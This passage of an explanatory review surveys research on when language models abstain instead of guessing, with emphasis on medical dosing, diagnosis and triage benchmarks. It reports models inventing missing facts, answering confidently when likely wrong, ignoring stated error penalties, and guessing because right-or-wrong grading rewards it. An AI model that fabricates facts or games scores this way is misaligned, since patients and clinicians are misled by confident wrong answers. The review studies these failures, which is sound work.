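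Asking repeatedly would probably not have caught many of them. Among the drugs with a known or likely liver risk and no direct evidence in the packet, the three answers from memory were the same for 80% to 100% of drugs, depending on the model.

The rule withholds an answer even when evidence exists, if the search misses it. Shi and colleagues searched PubMed again after the experiment and found direct evidence for five more drugs. The original pipeline had found evidence for only 9 of these 14 drugs, and only 13 of 31 relevant records. Every model had abstained on all five missed drugs, which made up about 13% of the 38 drugs on which the rule forced an abstention. The databases list four of the five as harmful. The true number of missed drugs may be higher, because the second search also covered only titles and abstracts.

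For those four drugs, an abstention was better than a false "low risk" but worse than the warning that the literature supported. A doctor may also read "no evidence of liver injury" as good news, so a system that works this way should list the sources it searched. When the researchers added entries from the reference databases to the packets of the two cheapest models, both stopped abstaining on all 32 drugs tested. The abstention rate under an evidence rule depends at least as much on the sources available as on the model.

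### Does search weaken abstention?

Letting a model search for evidence it missed can help it answer more questions correctly, but it can also make the model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 general questions, half of which had no answer. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, and abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

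One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, because its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models changed by between +0.5 and −5.9 points. A language model did the scoring and matched human judgments 84% of the time, so a shift of two or three points in a single model doesn't mean much. Search seems to weaken abstention, but only modestly for most models.

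The models did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. They abstained on 27.7% of these questions without search and on 22.0% with it. The ibuprofen question also lacks context, because a search returns many pages listing children's doses but none that give this child's weight.

The content of the search results partly explains the effect. The six models in this part of the study abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every relevant document suggested that there was none. The researchers did not assign documents to questions at random, so the second group of questions may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. Documents suggesting that there was no answer were also rare, at 13% to 22%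 of the results, as one would expect given that people seldom publish pages saying that a question has no answer.

Adding ten invented documents of this kind for each question raised abstention by only 3.6 points on average, possibly because the search tool ranked these documents too low. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised it more, from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

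In the liver audit, a separate step judged whether each document was direct evidence about the drug before the model could answer. The models in the search study received whatever the search tool returned. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the two studies suggest that search needs a similar relevance check before it can support an evidence rule.

### Do models use the confidence they have?

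A model's internal activity might contain a better estimate of p than anything it writes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an estimate in five reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers gave them maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key condition, and the prompt allowed "I don't know". The models abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the problems. In other cases they made up the missing fact or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of space, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information.

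The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's internal activity. For most models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time by the end of the model's working. When the researchers used this signal to steer the models towards abstaining, abstention rates rose to between 60.9% and 78.2%. Accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points.

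This is good evidence that the models held information they did not act on. It is weaker evidence that they "knew" the problems were unsolvable, since the classifier had learned what to look for from 2,000 labelled pairs. The models were also fairly small, and a missing condition in a maths problem is probably easier to detect than a missing fact about a patient.

Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about a different task. Every question had an answer, so the only issue was whether the model had the right one. They first measured each model's confidence without allowing it to abstain, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o became about 12 points less likely to abstain for every 10-point rise in confidence, and confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

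Researchers tested whether confidence causes a model to answer or abstain, using Gemma 3 27B, whose internals are open to study. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity while it was answering. The abstention rate fell to 7.0% when they raised confidence as far as they could, and rose to 66.5% when they lowered it. So Gemma uses its confidence to decide whether to answer.

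However, Gemma often answered when it was more likely wrong than right, because it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 38.6%. This threshold was 67.5% for Qwen, 74.2% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. By Chow's rule, Gemma's threshold implies that a wrong answer is about 1.6 times as bad as no answer, and GPT-4o's implies that it is about 4.3 times as bad. Nobody chose these ratios, and all four models had received the same advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

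The researchers also told the models which threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, though they did not follow it exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, for example, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Only Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold, so the study doesn't support a general claim that models underuse their confidence. The wording of the instruction mattered a lot. The first version had almost no effect on Gemma, and the researchers tried twenty paraphrases to find one that worked well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models ignored penalties for wrong answers, so models may follow an explicit threshold more easily than one they have to work out from a penalty.

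Even a model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain gains little if that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When GPT-4o could abstain, it withheld 56.6% of its answers, but its error rate on the rest fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. Judging by its score when it had to answer everything, roughly 340 of the 566 answers it withheld would have been right. A classifier that used Gemma's internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct also did poorly, with an AUROC of only 59%. It may be easier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a question can be answered than whether an answer is right, although the two studies used different models and measures.

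*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested four models that answer questions about chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers damaged the images, garbled the text, or paired questions with mismatched images. Entropy was only weakly correlated with correctness in every condition, so an entropy threshold would have been a poor way to decide which answers to withhold.

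A small classifier that read the models' internal activity did better. With fewer than 500 labelled examples, it improved the AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy measures, including semantic entropy. That is a real gain from a small addition, but if entropy alone scored 60%, the classifier would reach only 68% at best. The paper also uses it to separate damaged inputs, where the user could send a better image, from cases that are uncertain for other reasons. Ordinary software can catch some of these faults without using the model's confidence. It can measure how blurred an image is, or check that the scan and the question belong to the same patient, before the model produces any answer.

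## Why do language models guess?

Language models sometimes answer when they are more likely to be wrong than right, as Gemma did, even when they have some information about their own uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and test models. (A *hallucination* is a false but plausible statement that a model presents as fact.) The paper argues that some errors are unavoidable in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, but most of the tests they use to evaluate it give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so always guessing is the best strategy for a model tuned to do well on them.

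### Errors from pretraining

Training documents contain mistakes, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every document were true. Suppose a researcher mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and uses the model to sort them by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. A model that sorts badly must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements. It writes text from the same probabilities, so it will sometimes write those statements. In symbols,

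error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, so it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

A model can't sort true statements from false ones when the facts are arbitrary. A stranger's name doesn't show whether she was born on 4 March or 9 June, so if the date wasn't in its training text, a model can't tell the true statement from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing by counting those that appear exactly once in the training text. The method is based on an idea from Alan Turing that if many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20%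 of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which come to about 2 points with 100 million training examples, leaving 18% minus δ.

The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining pushes it to match its training documents, and a document that mentions a birthday usually gives the date. A system that answered only from a fixed database, and otherwise abstained, would never hallucinate, but it would imitate the training text poorly. The proof therefore explains where the errors come from, but not why they persist after post-training.

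A model is more likely to get a drug reaction wrong if it was described in only one case report than to get the standard children's dose of ibuprofen wrong, because that dose appears on many pages. Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Models also invent references to publications that many pages mention, which Kalai and colleagues suggest may reflect a poor internal representation of the facts. Their proof doesn't cover cases where the question lacks necessary information, such as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, because it assumes that the question and the reply are enough to tell whether the reply is wrong.

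### Tests that reward guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and any other reply earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets 40 right and 360 wrong, and scores 64%. A leaderboard would rank the guessing model higher, although it gave 360 wrong answers and the other model gave none. A clarifying question also earns 0, so a model that asks for a child's weight before giving a dose scores no better than one that makes up a dose.

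Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that guessing raises scores most reliably on multiple-choice tests, where a random choice among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while on free-text tests the model needs at least some idea of the answer to guess correctly. The same paper cites an audit of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions and in 57% of those on virology. A model that sensibly abstained on a faulty virology question would still get no credit.

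The effect also appears when real models are compared. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

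Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. Some also train on them directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model answers practice questions and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that the usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining in training either.

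### Scores with a threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right should expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, which is a slip.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

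The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues mostly uses another version, in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues write the threshold as τ and give 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − τ. All three versions lead to the same decisions, as the scores for a 75% threshold suggest.

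| Scoring rule at a 75% threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Multiplying the first row by 0.25 gives the third, and adding 0.75 to the third gives the second. All three rows are forms of Chow's rule in which the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for an abstention.

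Kalai and colleagues argue that each question should state the confidence threshold, because no single model can be best when the penalty for wrong answers is hidden. A cautious model scores higher under a heavy penalty, and a model that guesses more scores higher under a light one. If the question states the threshold, one model can in principle do well at every threshold. They also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence against all the tests that reward guessing.

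### Telling a model the threshold

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA questions. Stating a 50% threshold, where an error loses 1 point, raised every model's average score. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

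Mohamadi and colleagues found a more discouraging result. They gave eleven leading models maths, medical and science questions and told them that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and had error rates above 10%. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The studies used different questions, models and wording, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

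In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested how much the wording of the instructions matters, reusing the prompts from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Moon gave 500 factual questions to twelve model versions, made up of four small open models at three stages of post-training. The table shows their average abstention rate under different instructions, all but one of which state a threshold of 75%.

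| Instruction | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule, with 75% credit for abstaining | 20% |
| Original rule restated as a 3-point penalty for errors | 24% |
| Original rule restated with points for each outcome | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
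| Original rule, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. In one version, decisions were inconsistent on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

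Abstention had little room to rise because 93% of answers were already withheld at the 50% threshold. But four other models, which withheld between 38% and 66% of answers with the same line, raised their rate by at most 3.4 percentage points. Moon also told the twelve versions the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

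The models still abstained selectively. When Moon made them answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions, depending on the version. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions but were right on 81% to 84% of those. They abstained about as often at every threshold, which was far too often for a 50% threshold and not often enough for a 90% one. A medical evaluator who saw only the 91% abstention rate might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

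Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, on trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues found that larger models do abstain more when the stated threshold rises, though not by the right amount. For now, stating the threshold seems to be a weak control, and how well it works depends on the model.

### Training a model to abstain

If models guess because training rewards it, changing the reward should change how often they guess. In an early phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models, one with a right-or-wrong reward and one with a reward that penalised errors. They then tested both versions on two sets of questions, with penalties for wrong answers. The penalty-trained version scored higher in all six comparisons. On one set, Qwen3-14B averaged about 0.03 after penalty training and −0.13 after right-or-wrong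 training, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with different penalties for wrong answers. The model had to solve puzzles by working out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of harder ones. A model that had merely become reluctant to answer would have abstained about equally on both. This happened at a penalty of 20, when the model abstained on everything.

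The results on competition maths problems, with a larger model, were less clean.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors, but also about one correct answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 removed roughly three correct answers for every error, which is a good trade if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. Mohamadi and colleagues report the same general pattern on medical exam questions.

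Each of these models got its level of caution from training. When the researchers instead trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. An operator that needs one threshold for rash creams and another for infant doses may therefore need two models, or a threshold applied outside the model.

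Terven and colleagues compared those two approaches using Qwen3-14B. For the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning in four ways, with three runs each. For the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a *selector*, which estimates the probability that the model's proposed answer to a question is right. The system shows the answer only if this estimate is above the threshold. As a baseline, they used the original model's own estimate, adjusted for calibration. They tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement-learning runs.

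On 2,000 TriviaQA trivia questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. The extra coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, where the baseline had answered only two questions. At the looser threshold, coverage hardly changed, but the error rate fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

The differences between the four kinds of reinforcement learning varied too much from run to run to be conclusive. The training method may be part of the difficulty. The model writes eight replies to a question, and the training compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn about the penalty for an error only when the group also contains an abstention, which seldom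 happens if the model rarely abstains.

The selector also did worse on unfamiliar questions. On 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, it answered 9.5% and got 43% of those wrong. It scored better than the baseline but worse than always abstaining. The grading was strict about wording, and a partial human review found 40 correct answers among those marked wrong, but correcting them did not establish that the selector did better than always abstaining on NQ-Open. Moon had a similar problem with a simpler external threshold. It worked well at 50% when he calibrated it on the test questions, but at 75% it did worse than always abstaining when he calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on a different set. A hospital would therefore need to calibrate on questions from its own patients and check again when those questions change.

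Moon also trained one of the small models to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when he added "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds made its decisions more orderly, but the same sentence still removed its caution. Many patients would add a similar request.

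### How far does the incentive argument go?

Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, who wrote the 2025 paper with a fourth researcher, worked at OpenAI, and a developer benefits from blaming benchmarks that the whole industry shares. Readers can check the paper's proofs and list of benchmarks. Training experiments by Mohamadi and by Terven, who work at universities and research institutes, support the claim that rewards affect guessing, but they don't show that benchmark scores are the main reason commercial products guess. Moon found another possible contributor. In all four model families he tested, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose, by about 9 points on average, during the stage that trains a model on which of two replies is preferred, while accuracy barely changed.

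Developers also choose their own training rewards, and could penalise errors without waiting for leaderboards to change. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. If so, OpenAI partly decides how often its models guess.

In practice, people don't state thresholds. A parent asking about ibuprofen won't specify a 19-point penalty for errors, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search documents before answering. It deducts 4 points per error (a threshold of 80%) without disclosing the penalty, and so measures how the products behave as sold. This seems the better final test for a medical service, since the operator knows roughly what the stakes are and can set the threshold before any patient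 asks. A test with stated thresholds is still useful for checking whether the operator's setting has any effect.

Competition between products may be harder to change than benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut errors but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, and they note that lower accuracy hinders adoption. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the same safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A hospital can include such a penalty in the test it uses to choose a supplier. The public chooses chatbots without running any test, and people notice a missing answer at once but may never find out that an answer was wrong. Kalai and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not customer choices, so it is uncertain whether better scoring would be enough to make a company sell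 a chatbot that abstains more.

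## How often do medical models abstain when they should?

In most published tests, language models abstain on fewer than half of the medical questions that call for it. Researchers usually report this as *abstention recall*, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. For example, a model that abstains on 12 of 20 unanswerable questions has a recall of 60%. The figure depends heavily on how researchers pose the questions.

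### A baseline from 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, containing more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it was right on 88% of a sample labelled by people. It could count a reply with caveats as an abstention, so some hedged guesses were probably counted as abstentions.

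Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions about well-known unknowns and near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

In the best-known result, training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with similar models that lacked the training. Both often invented the missing fact or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working, much as the models in Liu and colleagues' study did on unsolvable maths problems. Letting them reason at greater length generally reduced abstention further. Two models are too few to show how reasoning training affects abstention in general, and developers have since released several generations of reasoning models.

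Kirichenko and colleagues also tested models saved at successive stages of training. Recall fell during the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, which fits the argument that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing.

### When every option is wrong

Most medical tests of abstention start from exam questions with a list of options. To build the benchmark MedQAbstain, Cocchieri and colleagues deleted the correct option from such questions and added "I abstain". They framed abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options. A gap in medical knowledge can't explain the result with hidden questions, because there was nothing to diagnose. A more likely explanation is that a list of options looks like an exam, where picking an answer is usually better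 than picking none.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models and varied the wording of the safe option. They used two sets of exam questions and a set of real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, and replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Three wrong options remained, so random guessing would select the safe one 25% of the time. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in only 30% of cases.

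All three options avoid a wrong diagnosis, but "None of the Above" is a definite answer, and in this test it was the correct one. GPT-5.2's 50% therefore measures how often it recognized that the other options were wrong. Its strict abstention rate is the 25% for "I don't know", the same as random choice would give. When the only options were one wrong answer and "I need assistance", the 17 models asked for assistance 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice.

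Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it generally widens as models get larger. This measure can mislead because the gap can widen even when a larger model does better on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and the abstention rate from 20% to 40%, the deficit grows from 30 to 40 percentage points. Some large models still did badly in absolute terms. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters chose "None of the Above" less often than random choice would have.

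### When a key fact is missing

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) kept the correct option and removed information from the question instead. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. A language model found the fact that mattered most in each question and rewrote the question without it. The researchers tested every question in four versions, with the fact present or missing and with or without an option to abstain.

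Human annotators checked 49 of the questions with a missing fact and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models in this check abstained on 5 of those 38, a recall of 13%, and abstained needlessly on 2 others. The sample is small, but a model that usually abstained when it should would be very unlikely to miss 33 of 38. The prompt may have discouraged abstaining, since it said that only one option was correct and asked the model to make its "best effort" to select it.

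Machcha and colleagues also used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty. They counted the options in the set that should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. They report that adding an option to abstain enlarged this set far more than removing the key fact did. Some of that growth comes simply from having one more option to include, so a larger set is poor evidence that a model has become more cautious. When GPT-4.1 nano reasoned step by step on the AMBOSS questions, its average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added. GPT-4.1, answering directly, showed the opposite pattern. The option to abstain added 0.30 to its average set, while the missing fact added 0.87.

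### Does an option to abstain help?

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain leads to safer behaviour, while Guo and colleagues conclude that adding "I don't know" leads models to choose more wrong answers. These can both be true because the two teams added the option to different questions. In MedAbstain, the correct answer was still on the list and the added option was the only way to avoid answering, so it could draw models away from wrong answers. In the relevant part of CLEAR, all the medical answers were wrong and "None of the Above" was already available, so "I don't know" may mostly have drawn models away from "None of the Above".

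The detailed results are more mixed than either conclusion. The table gives MedAbstain's figures for complete AMBOSS questions, which the models answered directly and without worked examples. Wrong answers are what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right, no option to abstain | Wrong, no option to abstain | Right, with the option | Wrong, with the option | Abstained |
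|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 54.6% | 34.3% | 29.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 37.7% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.3% | 43.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 33.4% | 63.6% | 36.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 0% |

The option to abstain clearly reduced errors for the two Qwen models. For every 100 questions, the smaller model gave about 26 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if an error is much worse than an abstention. But its abstention rate was already 36.7% on complete questions and rose only to 45.4% when the key fact was missing.

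The two GPT models never abstained and made slightly more errors when given the option to abstain, which is the effect Guo and colleagues describe. Their error rates rose by only 2 or 3 points on 700 questions, which could be chance, but those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano rose by about 5 points. All four GPT models have a recorded abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition. This is odd enough that someone should check whether the scoring missed their abstentions.

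CLEAR's results are mixed too. With both safe options available, the models chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of questions on average, depending on the dataset, and a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. On the *JAMA* cases, only 4 of the 17 models moved towards "I don't know" as one would expect. Among the rest, some chose more wrong answers than before and others chose fewer. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong answers rose by 3 points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on the licensing-exam questions. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions.

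So each finding holds for some models but not all. Designers who add an "I don't know" option should measure wrong answers with and without it on the model they are using, because the model may not use it.

### What newer models do

Many of the models in these tests are now old, and some of the better evidence on newer ones comes from tests on medical images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The lab gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know", which scored zero. A confident diagnosis earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong.

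The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude. Much of its points gap to the radiologists must therefore come from confident wrong answers. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence, so a hospital can't assume that a specialised medical model will be more cautious.

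A separate score, RadLE-H, rates whether a model hands uncertain cases to a radiologist. It combines how reliable the model's own answers are, what share of cases it answers, and how well it hands over the uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first. Meta had recently cut its hallucination rate nearly in half, largely because the model declined to answer more often. Grok 4.5 hallucinated more than its predecessor, so newer models don't all abstain more.

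The CRASH Lab has announced a full paper on RadLE 2.0. Its earlier paper, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025), covers the first version of the test. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy on that version of 51% for Gemini, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Accuracy has improved fast, but the two versions don't allow the same comparison for abstention.

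Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* offers weaker evidence on written cases. It scores the diagnostic safety of 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, GPT-6 Astra 68.8 and the older GPT-5.2 60.9. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, which is worse than a system that escalates every patient. These scores suggest some progress since GPT-5.2, but the reference answers were written by AI models, some of which are in the ranking. Cortico also set aside the harder cases, so the scores understate failures on complex patients.

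### How close are these tests to a patient's question?

Patients seldom supply a list of possible answers. Deleting the correct option tests whether a model can reject wrong suggestions, which matters when someone asks whether a rash is measles or chickenpox and it is neither. MedAbstain's questions with missing facts test a different problem, closer to that of a parent who asks about ibuprofen without giving the child's weight.

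Even so, a multiple-choice test doesn't let a model ask for the missing fact, which is the most useful response. A chatbot that always asks for a child's weight in conversation could still pick a dose when a prompt demands one of five options, and score zero. Models may also do worse in conversation, where the prompt doesn't mention that they may abstain. Low scores on these tests are good evidence that models give an answer when a prompt presses them to, but they don't show how often models fail to abstain in ordinary use.

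### The ChatGPT Health study

A study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, used more realistic cases. Mount Sinai researchers published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, and the institution's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises it. The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then tested each scenario under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies.

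ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the physicians did, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released data and found that the 52% figure represents 33 failures in 64 replies, all to only four scenarios. Two scenarios described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenarios accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. A physician who audited part of their study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

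The study can't fully settle whether ChatGPT Health guessed or failed to ask a question, because its prompt banned clarifying questions and required one of four letters as the answer. In one asthma scenario, however, Mount Sinai reports that the service identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting, so it already had the key fact and didn't need to ask for it. That advice was a guess if the study's physicians were right about the urgency, but it may have been defensible if the auditing physician was right. In a ketoacidosis case where the patient describes only symptoms, by contrast, the obvious next step is to ask for a blood-glucose reading, which could settle the matter.

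Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four scenarios, without the 16 variations, to six other models and changed the format of the question and the reply.

| Wording of the scenario | Form of the reply | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
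| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 20.8% |

The failures behind the 50% are milder than a reader might assume from its similarity to the original result. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical free-text reply advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models scored only the main recommendation in each reply, and often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

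Across all 60 scenarios, approximate keyword counts show that about 60% of the free-text replies made urgent care conditional on information the model lacked, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. So models that are allowed to ask for a missing fact often do, or give advice that covers both possibilities. A parent or patient can act on this advice, but only if someone is well enough to check the missing fact.

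The answer format doesn't always shift results in the same direction. In a separate asthma scenario, which language models drafted under a physician's direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The researchers collected new replies for each format, so some of the differences may reflect changes in the advice as well as in the scoring. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In the released data, it under-triaged one of the four emergencies when each was presented in its basic version, the fairest comparison with the six models.

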